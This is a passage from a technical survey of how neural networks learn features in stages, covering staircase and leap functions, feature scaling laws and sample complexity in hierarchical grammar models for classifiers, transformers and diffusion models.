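Taking σ_1φ_1 to be positive, both grow as e^(σ_1φ_1 t/√r), with q smaller than a by a factor of √r. The network fits the linear component when the product aq reaches order one, which happens when a is about r^(−1/4) and q is about r^(1/4). The exponential reaches that size at

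t ≈ √r · ln(1/r) / (4σ_1φ_1).

For each higher degree l, Berthier and colleagues conjectured a learning time of order r^(1/(2l)), and named the whole sequence the canonical learning order. With r = 0.000001 and all unknown constants set to 1, the network learns the linear component at t ≈ 0.0035, the quadratic at 0.032, the cubic at 0.1 and the quartic at 0.18. The ratio between successive times shrinks, so the later steps are hard to tell apart. Their simulations clearly showed the order only up to degree 2, because higher degrees would need a much smaller r and far more computation.

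These plateaus have a different cause from the ones in the table. The target has a linear component, so its information exponent is 1 and their lengths depend on r but not on d. If the conjecture holds, about d examples suffice to reach any fixed accuracy, whereas a network in the lazy regime needs about d^l examples for a component of degree l. The conjecture has exceptions. The network never learns a component of the target that σ lacks. The order also fails if the target has neither a constant nor a linear component, and Berthier and colleagues expect that it may fail whenever any component is missing.

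### What is now proved about the two-layer time scales

Berthier and colleagues derived the first two time scales with a standard but non-rigorous method. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026) proved them in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks* for infinitely wide networks, assuming that all the Hermite coefficients are positive. The network learns the constant component to a precision close to r within a time of about r·ln(1/r)/σ_0². It learns the linear component at the time given above, including the factor of 4.

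Their result for the quadratic component is partial. They used simplified equations that leave out the higher degrees and the term that stops the growth once the network has fitted this component. They could describe how the growth begins, on the conjectured time scale of r^(1/4), but not how it ends.

They also found a problem with Berthier and colleagues' argument for the higher degrees, which analysed each new component by itself and assumed that the components already learned no longer matter. After the linear stage, the remaining linear error can be as large as about r^(1/4). The equation for a multiplies this error by q, which is also about r^(1/4), so the product can be of order r^(1/2). The push towards the quadratic component, σ_2φ_2q², is also of order r^(1/2), so neither term is negligible.

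In simulations with r = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, leaving out the earlier constant and linear components made the quadratic component start growing much too soon. With them included, a small fraction of the neurons grew very large to fit the quadratic component, while the rest shifted to keep the other two correct. In an aligned linear network, by contrast, each mode grows independently of the others.

### When a network unlearns a feature

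If the output weights change more slowly than the other weights, a network can find the direction u and later lose it. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of feature learning and unlearning*, analysed very wide networks in which every neuron starts with the same positive output weight a. The overlap q rises quickly while a hardly changes. Both then drift slowly along a curve in the (q, a) plane, and the direction of this drift determines whether the network retains u or loses it.

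In one direction, q settles at a value above zero and the network keeps the feature. In the other, q falls back to zero while a grows without limit. The product aq approaches φ_1/σ_1, so the network still fits the linear component, but its neurons are almost perpendicular to u and it ends up in the lazy regime. The loss keeps falling throughout, so the loss curve alone does not show that the network is losing the feature.

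Imai and colleagues proved that unlearning occurs when the nonlinear parts of the target and of σ are mismatched and the output weights start above a certain threshold. In the simplest case, the mismatch means that the quadratic coefficients of the target and σ have opposite signs, and q then shrinks as t^(−1/3), so it halves each time t grows eightfold.

The proof assumes that q and a change on clearly separate time scales, and the numerical solutions support this assumption. Simulated networks with 500 and 1,000 neurons also gradually lost their overlap over 10,000 steps.

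### Why x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 is easier than x_1x_2x_3

Some multi-index targets contain easy components that help the network learn the hard ones. Let the input be d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and compare the target x_1x_2x_3 with the target x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3. Both depend on the same three variables, which the network has to pick out from all d.

With the product alone, finding one or two of the variables does not help, because the answer is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the sum, x_1 correlates with the answer by itself, so the network can find it quickly. Once the network represents x_1, the term x_1x_2 gives it a similarly strong signal about x_2, and x_1x_2x_3 then does the same for x_3.

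In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) defined this structure. In a staircase function, every product of two or more variables contains a variable that can be removed to leave another product in the function. They trained a five-layer residual network on 30 variables to learn the ten-step staircase ending in x_1x_2···x_10. The network learned the products in order of degree and reached almost zero error. With the same settings, it learned nothing when the target was x_1x_2···x_10 alone.

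They also proved that a deep network can learn staircase functions in polynomial time, but this theorem needs a different network and algorithm from the ones in the experiment:

- The connections are sparse and random, and every layer also receives some of the raw inputs.
- Each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a bias, and the network's output is the sum of all the neurons.
- All weights start at zero. The algorithm trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer, while everything else stays fixed.
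- Before training a neuron, the algorithm adds small random noise to its weights. Afterwards it sets the smallest weights to zero.

For x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, most neurons stay blank because nothing they could compute would reduce the error. The first useful neuron receives x_1 and the constant 1, and learns to output x_1. A neuron in a later layer that receives this output and x_2 can then learn x_1x_2 by squaring, since x_1x_2 = (x_1 + x_2)²/2 − 1 when both inputs are ±1. A third neuron combines x_1x_2 with x_3. The theorem shows how a network can build new features from earlier ones, but the training procedure fixes the order of the layers in advance. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that ordinary residual networks also learn staircases efficiently.

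### The leap

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) studies a weaker condition for two-layer networks. It requires only that a function's products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable to those before it. The function x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 meets this condition, although it is not a staircase in the 2021 sense because it has no product of two variables. The paper proves that the condition is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for very wide networks to learn a function of a few variables from about d examples.

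Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this idea to functions with larger gaps. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any product adds, when the products are in the order that makes this number as small as possible. They conjectured that the number of online steps is, up to logarithmic factors,

d^max(Leap − 1, 1).

| Target | Leap | Steps | For d = 10,000 |
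|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 | 1 | d | 10⁴ |
| x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 | 2 | d | 10⁴ |
| x_1x_2x_3 | 3 | d² | 10⁸ |
| x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2···x_6 | 3 | d² | 10⁸ |
| x_1x_2···x_6 | 6 | d⁵ | 10²⁰ |

In the last two rows, adding x_1x_2x_3 to the target as an intermediate step makes the product of six variables learnable in d² steps instead of d⁵. For Gaussian inputs, the definition counts a new variable once for each degree, so the degree-k Hermite polynomial of a single variable has leap k. The formula then agrees with the d^(k−1) threshold for the information exponent.

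Abbe and colleagues tested the idea on the target x_1 + x_1···x_5 + x_1···x_9 + x_1···x_14, with d = 100 and both layers trained together. The network learned the four terms one after another, with plateaus between them. The successive leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5, so the predicted times are of order d, d³, d³ and d⁴.

Abbe and colleagues proved a narrower result than they conjectured. Their proof covers a subclass of targets with Gaussian inputs and assumes the two layers are trained separately with modified gradient steps. It shows the sequence of plateaus only when each leap is larger than the one before. The conjecture itself excludes a small set of exceptional coefficients and assumes fresh examples at every step. If training can reuse examples, they expect about d^max(Leap/2, 1) distinct examples to be enough.

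### Many features of unequal strength

The loss curves of large models often fall smoothly, as a power of training time, with no visible steps. This is still compatible with learning in steps if there are many features and each arrives at a different time. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved this for targets of the form

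y = Σ_p p^(−β) φ(u_p·x),

where the directions u_p are perpendicular to one another, β > ½ controls how quickly the features get weaker, and φ is an even function with information exponent k > 2. Both layers train together on fresh examples. The network learns feature p in a sharp transition at about

t ≈ p^β · d^(k/2 − 1).

The second factor is the waiting time for a single neuron, and the first factor lengthens this time for weaker features. The total loss falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network runs out of neurons.

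With β = 1, for example, feature p arrives at a time proportional to p. If there are very many features, 39% of the initial loss remains after the first arrives, 5.8% after the tenth and 0.6% after the hundredth. Each feature still arrives suddenly, but the later drops in loss are too small and too numerous to stand out. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence that a network learns its features gradually.

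The proof of Ren and colleagues relies on the long plateaus that occur for k > 2, which keep the features from interfering with one another. For k = 2, the plateaus last only about log d and the features interact. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues solved this case for φ(z) = z² − 1 in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) and found the same pattern. The network learns the features in order of strength, with feature p learned at a time proportional to p^β, and the loss follows the same power law.

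These results describe training with unlimited fresh data. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how many features a learner can find in a fixed training set. For even link functions with a quadratic component, feature p becomes detectable with about p^(2β)·d examples. With β = 1, the tenth feature therefore needs 100 times as many examples as the first, but takes only 10 times as long to learn on the exact expected loss. Features appear in the same order as training time or training set size increases, but with different spacing. The result for training set size holds for the best possible estimator and for a matching spectral method, which the paper relates to gradient descent with a very small learning rate.

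Defilippis and colleagues state that "hierarchical" in their title refers to the relative importance of features, not to features built from other features. A similar caveat applies to most work on these plateaus. Berthier and colleagues order components by degree, and the leap counts new variables, whereas in the RHM, higher-level features are built from lower-level ones. A two-layer network has only one layer of hidden features, so its plateaus cannot show whether a lower layer learns before a higher one.

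## How can a network find low-level features from labels alone?

A classifier trained on the RHM receives strings of letters and one class label per string. Nothing in the data marks which letter pairs are synonyms. The higher layers cannot combine level-1 symbols until a lower layer represents them, yet representing them seems useful only if the higher layers can already combine them. A staircase function avoids a similar problem because x_1 correlates with the answer by itself. Cagnetta and colleagues showed that in random grammars, a single pair of letters also correlates with the class by itself, making some classes slightly more likely than others.

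### Synonyms share their class frequencies

An example adapted from Petrini uses a grammar with two levels, three classes (A, B and C) and three level-1 symbols (1, 2 and 3). The table shows two ways to divide the nine possible pairs of level-1 symbols among the classes.

| Class | Uneven rules | Even rules |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 / 1 2 / 2 3 | 1 1 / 2 2 / 3 3 |
| B | 1 3 / 2 1 / 3 2 | 1 2 / 2 3 / 3 1 |
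| C | 2 2 / 3 1 / 3 3 | 1 3 / 2 1 / 3 2 |

Under the uneven rules, the symbol 1 appears on the left twice in class A, once in class B and never in class C. A string that starts with 1 therefore belongs to classes A, B and C with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For strings that start with 2, the probabilities are all 1/3, and for strings that start with 3, they are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

The learner never receives the symbol 1, only one of its synonyms, say "a a", "b c" or "c b". But the choice of synonym does not depend on anything higher in the tree, so all three have the same class probabilities. A learner could therefore find synonyms by counting how often each letter pair starts a string of each class, then grouping the pairs whose frequencies match.

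Under the even rules, every symbol appears once on each side in every class. All the probabilities are therefore 1/3, so counting single pairs gives no information. Petrini notes that random draws can produce such rules, but that the chance of this approaches zero as the numbers of classes and synonyms grow.

### How many examples the counting takes

In a finite training set, synonyms have slightly different frequencies by chance. The learner can group them only if these chance differences (the noise) are smaller than the real differences between pairs that are not synonyms (the signal).

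To estimate the signal, consider one class and the first letter pair of its strings. Going down the tree from the class to this pair takes L choices, each among m rules, so there are m^L routes. They lead to mv different letter pairs, which gives m^L/(mv) routes per pair on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from pair to pair, though never between synonyms. A count that averages n typically varies by about √n, or 1/√n of its size, so

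signal ≈ (m^L / (mv))^(−1/2).

For the noise, note that a training set of P examples contains on average P/(n_c m v) strings that belong to a given class and start with a given pair. These counts also vary by about the square root of their size:

noise ≈ (P / (n_c m v))^(−1/2).

Setting the two equal gives the sample complexity,

P* ≈ n_c m^L.

The vocabulary size v cancels out. A larger vocabulary spreads the examples over more pairs, which makes the counts noisier, but it also leaves fewer routes per pair, which makes the real differences larger by the same factor. The estimate of the signal assumes the routes are independent. Cagnetta and colleagues also derived the same formula for large m and n_c with a full calculation that doesn't need this assumption.

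For n_c = m = v = 8, L = 3 and s = 2, there are 512 routes from a class to the first pair and 64 possible pairs, so each pair has 8 routes on average. The signal is 1/√8, or about 35%, so a typical letter pair shifts the probability of a class from 12.5% to about 8% or 17%.

| P | Examples per class and pair | Noise | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 100% | 35% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 35% | 35% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 12.5% | 35% |

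The two match at P = 8·8³ = 4,096. This grammar generates 8⁸ strings, or about 16.8 million, so 4,096 examples are about 0.02% of the total. That is still many more than the theoretical minimum. Petrini estimates that a learner able to search through all possible grammars would need only about L·v^s examples, which is 192 here.

The formula also shows how P* grows with the length of the strings, d = s^L. In this case m^L equals d³, so doubling the length multiplies P* by 8. The total number of strings grows exponentially with d, from 8⁸ to 8¹⁶ when the length doubles from 8 to 16.

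### One step of gradient descent

Counting is something a statistician would do, but gradient descent does a version of it too. Cagnetta and colleagues showed this with a two-layer network that receives only the first letter pair of each string:

F(x) = (1/H) Σ_h a_h σ(w_h·x).

Here H is the number of hidden neurons, and σ replaces negative values with zero. The input x has one entry for each possible pair, equal to 1 if that pair is present and 0 otherwise. Each neuron h therefore has a separate weight for each pair, and its response to the pair μ before applying σ, f_h(μ), is its weight for μ. All these weights start at 1. The output weights a_{h,α}, one per class α, are random and stay fixed.

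With very many neurons, the random output weights average out and the network starts by giving every class the same probability, 1/n_c. Leaving out the learning rate, the first gradient step then changes neuron h's response to the pair μ by

Δf_h(μ) = Σ_α a_{h,α} · (N(μ; α) − N(μ)/n_c) / P.

N(μ; α) is the number of training strings of class α that start with μ, and N(μ) is the number across all classes. The bracket is the difference between the actual count and the count expected if μ were unrelated to the class. A learner looking for synonyms would compare these differences.

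Suppose there are two classes, P = 1,000, and a neuron with output weights 1 and −0.5. The counts below are invented.

| Pair | Stands for | Class 1 | Class 2 | Change in response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m a | 12 | 60 | 40 | 0.015 |
| e e | 12 | 58 | 42 | 0.012 |
| d h | 5 | 35 | 65 | −0.0225 |

The two synonyms move almost together, and the third pair moves in the opposite direction. As P grows, the counts of synonyms approach the same proportions and their responses converge. Simulations of this one-step setting confirmed that the hidden layer's sensitivity to synonym swaps fell from about 1 to about 0 near P = n_c m^L, for several values of L, v and n_c.

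Applying the same weights to every patch, as convolutional networks do, doesn't reduce the number of examples needed in this calculation. Averaging over patches shrinks the noise, but it shrinks the signal by the same factor, because a pair that favours one class in the first position may favour another class in the third.

Each neuron mixes the counts of all classes into one number. An algorithm that instead compares the full list of class frequencies needs only about √n_c·m^L examples, or 1,450 instead of 4,096 in the case above. Cagnetta and colleagues derived this for grammars that allow every string, and confirmed it with a procedure that alternates single gradient steps with explicit clustering. They left open whether ordinary training of a whole network could do as well.

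The one-step calculation explains how the label can shape the lowest layer before any higher layer has learned anything. It covers a single layer, with fixed weights above it and inputs that already encode each pair as a unit. Whether full deep networks need the same number of examples has to be tested experimentally.

### What trained networks do

Cagnetta and colleagues trained several kinds of network until their training loss was almost zero, then measured the error on new strings from the same grammar.

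On grammars with L = s = 2 and n_c = m = v, two-layer fully connected networks learned only after training on a sizeable share of all the strings the grammar could produce. The number of examples they needed just to bring the error down to 70% of the guessing rate was proportional to the total number of strings.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks in the feature-learning regime, with L + 1 layers and patches that matched the grammar's groups of s symbols. The error stayed high for small training set sizes P and then dropped sharply. They defined P* as the training set size at which the error falls below a tenth of the error rate of random guessing, and found P* ≈ n_c m^L as they varied the number of levels, synonyms and classes. Vocabulary size did not affect P*, as expected from the cancellation of v. The second layer also stopped responding to level-1 synonym swaps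 at this training set size.

Deep fully connected networks, which have no built-in patches, followed the same law with an extra factor of about 2^L when s = 2. Adding more layers than the grammar has levels hardly changed their results. A deep network therefore needs fewer examples when the locations of the groups are built in, but it can learn the grammar without them.

Lazy networks need exponentially many examples when the grammar allows every string, but for P well below P*, their error followed the same curve as in the feature-learning regime, because a fixed kernel can also use correlations between single patches and the label. At larger P the curves separated, because the lazy networks could not replace letter pairs with the symbols they stand for.

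These experiments are good evidence for the formula's dependence on m, n_c and L, but Ren and colleagues describe the formula as a conjecture based on numerical results and heuristic arguments. Their proof that roughly m^L examples suffice applies to training one layer at a time, not to ordinary training.

Cagnetta and colleagues also applied the formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes. With L = 3 and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol (m), it gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This is weak evidence, since the range is wide and nobody has measured L or m for photographs.

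### Why all the levels appear at the same training set size

In the grammar with n_c = m = v = 8 and L = 3, the network's sensitivity to synonym swaps fell at the same training set size P for all three levels. This is probably because the lowest level is the hardest to learn from labels, so a training set large enough to learn level 1 is more than large enough to learn the others.

According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026), each unresolved grammar rule on the path between a group of symbols and the label multiplies the number of examples needed by m. A letter pair is L rules away from the label. Once the network has replaced letter pairs with level-1 symbols, pairs of those symbols are only L − 1 rules away, and the network faces the same problem in a grammar with one fewer level.

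| Level to learn | Rules between group and class | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8·8³ = 4,096 |
| 2, after level 1 | 2 | 8·8² = 512 |
| 3, after levels 1 and 2 | 1 | 8·8 = 64 |

With 1,000 examples, a network could learn levels 2 and 3 if it received the level-1 symbols directly, but it learns none of the levels from letters because it cannot identify those symbols. It can identify them with about 4,096 examples, which is eight times as many as level 2 requires.

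Korchinski and colleagues state that the lowest level is the hardest step in classification. The numbers for levels 2 and 3 are inferences from their rule, as is the conclusion that this is why the three sensitivities fall together. The order is different when a network predicts missing symbols instead of a class, because neighbouring symbols are much closer to each other in the tree than to the root.

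This argument concerns the training set size P and doesn't determine the order in which levels appear over training time τ. During a single run with 5,000 examples, level 1 might appear thousands of steps before level 2, or only a few. Training set size and training time are easy to confuse. For the same experiment, a caption in Petrini's thesis describes the layers as learning to ignore synonyms "at the same time", while the paper by Cagnetta and colleagues uses "at the same training set size".

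The relative signal of a level-2 group is √m times that of a level-1 group, or about 2.8 times in this grammar, so in such a run level 2 might be learned soon after level 1. But this ratio compares correlations in the data, not speeds of learning. The upper layers change throughout training, and they might start to use level-1 symbols before the lower layers have fully separated them.

### Parts of varying length

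In the RHM every group has exactly s symbols, so the learner can know in advance where each group begins and ends, which is not possible with sentences. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) extends the model to grammars in which each symbol has m_2 rules that produce two symbols and m_3 rules that produce three. With L levels, the strings have between 2^L and 3^L letters, and the learner must still predict the top symbol.

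The learner now also has to find the boundaries between parts. Suppose "a b c" is a legal triple and "a b" is a legal pair. When a string contains "a b c", those letters might form one part, or "a b" might be one part and "c" the start of the next. Each triple or pair still belongs to only one symbol, but a stretch of text can have several readings, and sometimes a whole string has two readings with different classes.

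Parley and colleagues proposed an algorithm that resolves this with the same kind of correlations:

1. Measure how the presence of each adjacent letter pair, anywhere in the string, covaries with each class. Pairs that the grammar produces as a unit have a much stronger link to the class than letters that merely happen to be neighbours, so keep only the pairs above a threshold.
2. Group these pairs by their pattern of covariance across the classes. Each group stands for one level-1 symbol.
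3. Do the same for triples, after subtracting the covariance that comes from the pairs inside them. Assign each remaining triple to the group whose pattern it matches.
4. Mark every stretch of letters that could be a level-1 symbol under these rules, and repeat the procedure with those symbols in place of letters.

Step 4 also marks some stretches that fit a rule by accident. Parley and colleagues proved that the contribution of these false matches becomes negligible for very large vocabularies, and that the algorithm then recovers the rules if it has the exact covariances.

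With a finite training set, the number of examples needed to learn the three-symbol rules of level ℓ is about

P*_ℓ ≈ v m_3 · (2m_2 / p_2²)^(L−ℓ),

where p_2 is the probability that a symbol produces two symbols instead of three. The lowest level again needs the most. For example, take v = 16, m_2 = 4, m_3 = 64, p_2 = ½ and L = 3. Leaving out constant factors, level 3 needs about 1,000 examples, level 2 about 33,000 and level 1 about a million.

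Only m_2 appears in the factor for the levels above, although most of the rules produce three symbols. The strongest correlations come from branches of the tree where every higher rule produces two symbols, since there are fewer such rules to average over. These branches become rarer as the tree gets deeper, which is why p_2 appears in the formula.

Parley and colleagues conjectured that a deep network needs as many examples as the most demanding level requires. They tested this on convolutional networks, on transformers (which combine information across a string through attention) and on a special network with separate filters for pairs and triples. In all three, the learning curves for different vocabulary sizes lined up when they divided P by the predicted P*. With three levels, the special network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the ordinary convolutional network fell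 in between. In strongly ambiguous grammars, where even perfect knowledge of the rules leaves some classes uncertain, the convolutional networks reached the lowest possible loss.

Matching P* in three architectures is good evidence that the networks depend on the same correlations as the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they carry out the algorithm's steps. Parley and colleagues point out that their theory does not describe gradient descent. They name two operations that still need to be explained in terms of gradient descent: subtracting the contribution of the pairs, and keeping track of which symbols are next to each other. Their grammars also have the same number of levels along every branch, which isn't true of real sentences.

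### When the parts have no link to the label

The even rules in the first table test the whole explanation. Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks on grammars with two or three levels in which every group of symbols was equally common in all classes. The network's patches still matched the tree, and the only difference was that low-level groups no longer correlated with the label. The networks' error stayed close to that of guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings, especially when the vocabulary had more than two symbols.

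With v = m = n_c = 2, these grammars reduce to the parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. The isolated product x_1x_2x_3 poses the same difficulty. Learning from labels therefore requires the small parts to be informative by themselves, even when the data is hierarchical and the network's structure matches the hierarchy.

Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, proved limits of this kind for functions built as a tree on independent inputs. They measured noise stability, the correlation between a function's output on an input and its output on a slightly corrupted copy. Let ρ be the correlation between each input variable and its corrupted version. If a fraction ε of the variance at each node of the tree comes from nonlinear terms (products of two or more of its inputs),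 passing through one level reduces the correlation from ρ to at most

(1 − ε)ρ + ερ².

When there are many levels, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth. If the nodes have no linear part (ε = 1), as with parity, it shrinks doubly exponentially.

The difference is large in a tree of five levels with three branches at every node, which has 3⁵ = 243 inputs, each with ρ = 0.9. The correlation at the top is about 0.55 if every node outputs the majority of its three inputs, but 0.9²⁴³, or about 8·10⁻¹², if every node outputs their parity. A majority has ε = ¼, so each input is still correlated with the output of its node, and through it with the output at the top.

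A function with low noise stability is slow to learn because it has almost no correlation with any combination of just a few inputs. Li and Mossel applied this to fully connected networks trained by gradient descent with added noise, where the starting weights are symmetric across inputs and half of the inputs are irrelevant. The error stays near 50% until the number of steps, the size of the network or the precision of the gradient is large enough to offset the tiny correlation. If the depth grows as the logarithm of the number of inputs, the required effort is at least polynomial in the number of inputs when the nodes have a linear part, and exponential when the nodes are parity-like.

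These limits are consistent with the success on the RHM. The factor m^L is also exponential in the number of levels, but it is polynomial in the length of the string because the length grows as s^L. Li and Mossel also note that the positive results for data generated from a label, like the RHM, concern cases in which the inputs retain enough information about the label.

The proofs for deep networks assume that this information is available. Ren and colleagues' first condition for their method is that the label correlates with the lower-level parts. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* assumes that each example comes with labels for several levels, which gives the lower layers their own targets.

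## In what order are levels learned when a network predicts or generates data?

A classifier trained on the RHM predicts the symbol at the top of the tree. Language models and diffusion models train without labels and predict the letters at the bottom. This makes the lowest rules the easiest to detect, whereas for a classifier they are the hardest. These networks learn the levels one after another as the training set grows.

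In next-token prediction, a model receives the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a small unit of text, such as a word or, in the RHM, a letter. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied a simpler version in which the network predicts only the last letter of each string. For the string m a d h k b l n, it receives the first seven letters and must predict n.

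When a diffusion model trains on the RHM, random letters replace some of the letters in a string, and the network has to predict the originals. To generate a new string, the trained model starts from random letters and removes the noise in many small steps.

### Correlations weaken with distance in the tree

In the running example, γ becomes F A, then 12 5 7 11, and finally m a d h k b l n. The letter l is most closely related to n, since both come from the symbol 11. The letters k and b are related to n through A, and the first four letters are related to it only through γ.

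The correlation between a letter μ in one position and a letter ν in another is

C(μ, ν) = Prob(μ and ν) − Prob(μ) · Prob(ν),

which is zero if the two are independent. Cagnetta and Wyart calculated its typical size for random grammars with large v and m. If the lowest common ancestor of the two positions is at level ℓ, then

C_ℓ ≈ √((1 − f) / (v³ m^(2ℓ−1))),

where f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of all possible groups that are legal, here ¼. Moving the common ancestor up one level adds a choice among m rules on each of the two branches, which divides the correlation by m.

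A correlation measured on P strings has noise of about 1/(v√P). The correlation stands out from this noise when P is larger than

P_ℓ ≈ v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − f).

The product v m^(2ℓ−1) counts the choices that determine the two letters. There are v choices for the common ancestor, m for its rule, and m² for each level below.

The table applies these formulas to the running example. It gives each correlation as a percentage of 1/256, the probability of any given pair of letters if the letters were independent.

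| Letters | Common ancestor with n | Typical correlation | Examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | 11 (level 1) | 173% | 85 |
| k b | A (level 2) | 43% | 1,400 |
| m a d h | γ (level 3) | 11% | 22,000 |

With 1,000 examples, the noise on this scale is about 51%, so only the correlation with l is clearly visible. A small training set therefore has much the same effect as a short context.

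### From correlations to steps in the loss

To use the more distant letters, a network could memorise which last letter follows each combination of the other seven, but the grammar has 262,144 strings. Hidden symbols make the task much smaller. If the network has learned that k b stands for 7 and m a d h for F, it needs only F, 7 and l to predict n. These three symbols and the last letter have v·m³ = 1,024 legal combinations.

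The network can find the hidden symbols much as a classifier does, by grouping pairs with matching correlations, but it uses their correlations with the last letter instead of the class label. A given pair is rarer than a given letter, but this reduces the correlation and the noise by the same factor, so the threshold for grouping pairs like k b is still P_2.

To find F, the network needs P_3 examples, enough to detect how the pairs m a and d h correlate with the last letter. Once it has replaced these pairs with 12 and 5, it can group 12 5 with the other synonyms of F. This grouping needs no extra data, because hidden symbols correlate with the last letter more strongly than the letters below them do.

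At each threshold, the network can use more of the string, and fewer last letters remain possible. Let N_ℓ be the average number of letters that still fit when the network uses everything below the level-ℓ ancestor of the last letter. Then N_0 = v, and

N_ℓ = 1 + (v − 1)(m N_{ℓ−1} − 1)/(v^s − 1).

The 1 counts the correct letter, and the second term counts other letters that fit by chance. The loss is at most the logarithm of N_ℓ.

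| Training set size | Letters in use | Last letters that fit | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 85 | None | 16 | 2.77 |
| 85 to 1,400 | l | 4.7 | 1.55 |
| 1,400 to 22,000 | k b l | 2.0 | 0.72 |
| Above 22,000 | All seven | 1.4 | 0.35 |

In a grammar with many levels, these steps together form a power law. Each step requires m² times as many examples (P) and multiplies the excess loss (the loss above its limit for unlimited data) by about f. The excess loss therefore falls as P^(log f/(2 log m)), which is 1/√P for the values of v and m used here.

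Cagnetta and Wyart tested this on three-layer transformers, using grammars with L = 3, s = 2, v = 32 and m = 8 or 11. The loss fell in steps at training set sizes close to those predicted. When they shortened the context to the last s^ℓ − 1 letters before the target, the loss followed the first ℓ steps and then stopped falling. This is good evidence that each step comes from using a larger part of the string. In convolutional networks, the internal layers also became insensitive to synonym swaps at higher and higher levels as P grew.

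These experiments used a separately trained network for each training set size P. Cagnetta and Wyart note that they have no proof connecting their strategy of grouping synonyms to gradient descent. They conjecture that the link between training set size and usable context also holds for real text.

### The same order within one training run

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, followed individual networks during training, with 128 fresh strings at every training step. The loss of a four-layer transformer again fell in a series of drops, this time as training went on. To see what caused each drop, they changed the input in two ways. One change replaced a hidden symbol and everything below it. The other, a synonym swap, kept the symbol but chose a different rule for it.

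After the first drop in the loss, the last layer responded only to changes in the letter next to the target. It then began to respond to more distant hidden symbols, in order of their level. Each time, the layer also became sensitive to the synonym swap at first, but this faded. So the network began to use a new part of the string before it had fully merged the synonyms there. Convolutional networks behaved the same way.

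The order in τ therefore matches the order in P, at least with fresh data, where the number of examples grows with every step.

### Transformers need more examples than convolutional networks

The transformers and convolutional networks in these experiments learned the levels in the same order but at different rates. In the RHM, a pair of letters stands for the same symbol wherever it appears. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every patch, so once it has learned which pairs are synonyms from nearby pairs like k b, it can also merge m a with its synonyms. It can then detect correlations between the last letter and the pair 12 5, which are stronger than those between the last letter and m a.

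A learner that cannot transfer the rules between positions must detect the weak correlation between the last letter and m a directly. Cagnetta and colleagues derived the number of examples that each kind of learner needs to identify the level-ℓ symbols:

- v·m^(2ℓ+1) if it learns the rules separately at each position
- v·m^(ℓ+2) if it shares them between positions

For level 1 these are equal. For level 2, the running example needs 16,384 examples without sharing and 4,096 with it.

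They compared the two formulas with training curves on a grammar with v = 16 and m = 4, as in the running example, but with four levels. The predicted excess loss falls as 1/√τ for transformers and as 1/τ for convolutional networks, and the measured curves matched these predictions. Transformers trained with plain stochastic gradient descent were slower than those trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, but only by a constant factor, so the optimiser did not explain the gap between the architectures.

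A further experiment suggests that weight sharing is the cause. Locally connected networks have the same patches as convolutional networks, but separate weights for each patch. Their first two loss steps came at about the same time as those of the convolutional networks, but the third and fourth came later. Rescaling the time axis by a constant made this later part of the loss curve match the transformer's.

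The gap may occur only when the network predicts just the last letter. Korchinski and colleagues trained transformers to fill in masked letters anywhere in the string, and the number of examples needed to learn the whole grammar grew as v·m^(L+1), as in the formula with sharing. This is probably because every pair then has a target letter close by, so the network no longer has to learn the synonyms at the start of the string from a letter at the end.

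### Diffusion models

Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models with a U-Net, a convolutional network in which an encoder shrinks the string and a decoder expands it again. Each of the L encoder blocks combines s neighbouring positions into one, and the decoder blocks reverse this. Skip connections carry the output of each encoder block straight to the decoder block of the same size. Each layer had 8,192 channels. They stopped training when the validation loss levelled off or began to rise.

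When there is very little noise, the task resembles last-letter prediction. Suppose only the first letter of m a d h k b l n is wrong, and the network has to recover the m from the other seven letters. Its neighbour a is useful as soon as the network has learned the legal letter pairs. To use d h, the network has to identify the symbol 5, which takes about v·m³ examples. It can then use level-1 symbols in place of letters and measure correlations between the first letter and the pair 7 11.

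In general, the useful correlation is between a letter and a group of level-(ℓ−2) symbols whose common ancestor is at level ℓ. Leaving out the factor 1 − f, its typical size is 1/√(v³ m^(ℓ+2)), and the noise is 1/√(v² m P). Setting them equal gives

P*_ℓ ≈ v·m^(ℓ+1).

Each further level multiplies the amount of training data needed by m instead of m². The hidden symbols keep one branch of the path short, so only the branch leading to the predicted letter gets longer.

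| Level | Transformer predicting the last letter, v·m^(2ℓ−1) | Diffusion model, v·m^(ℓ+1) |
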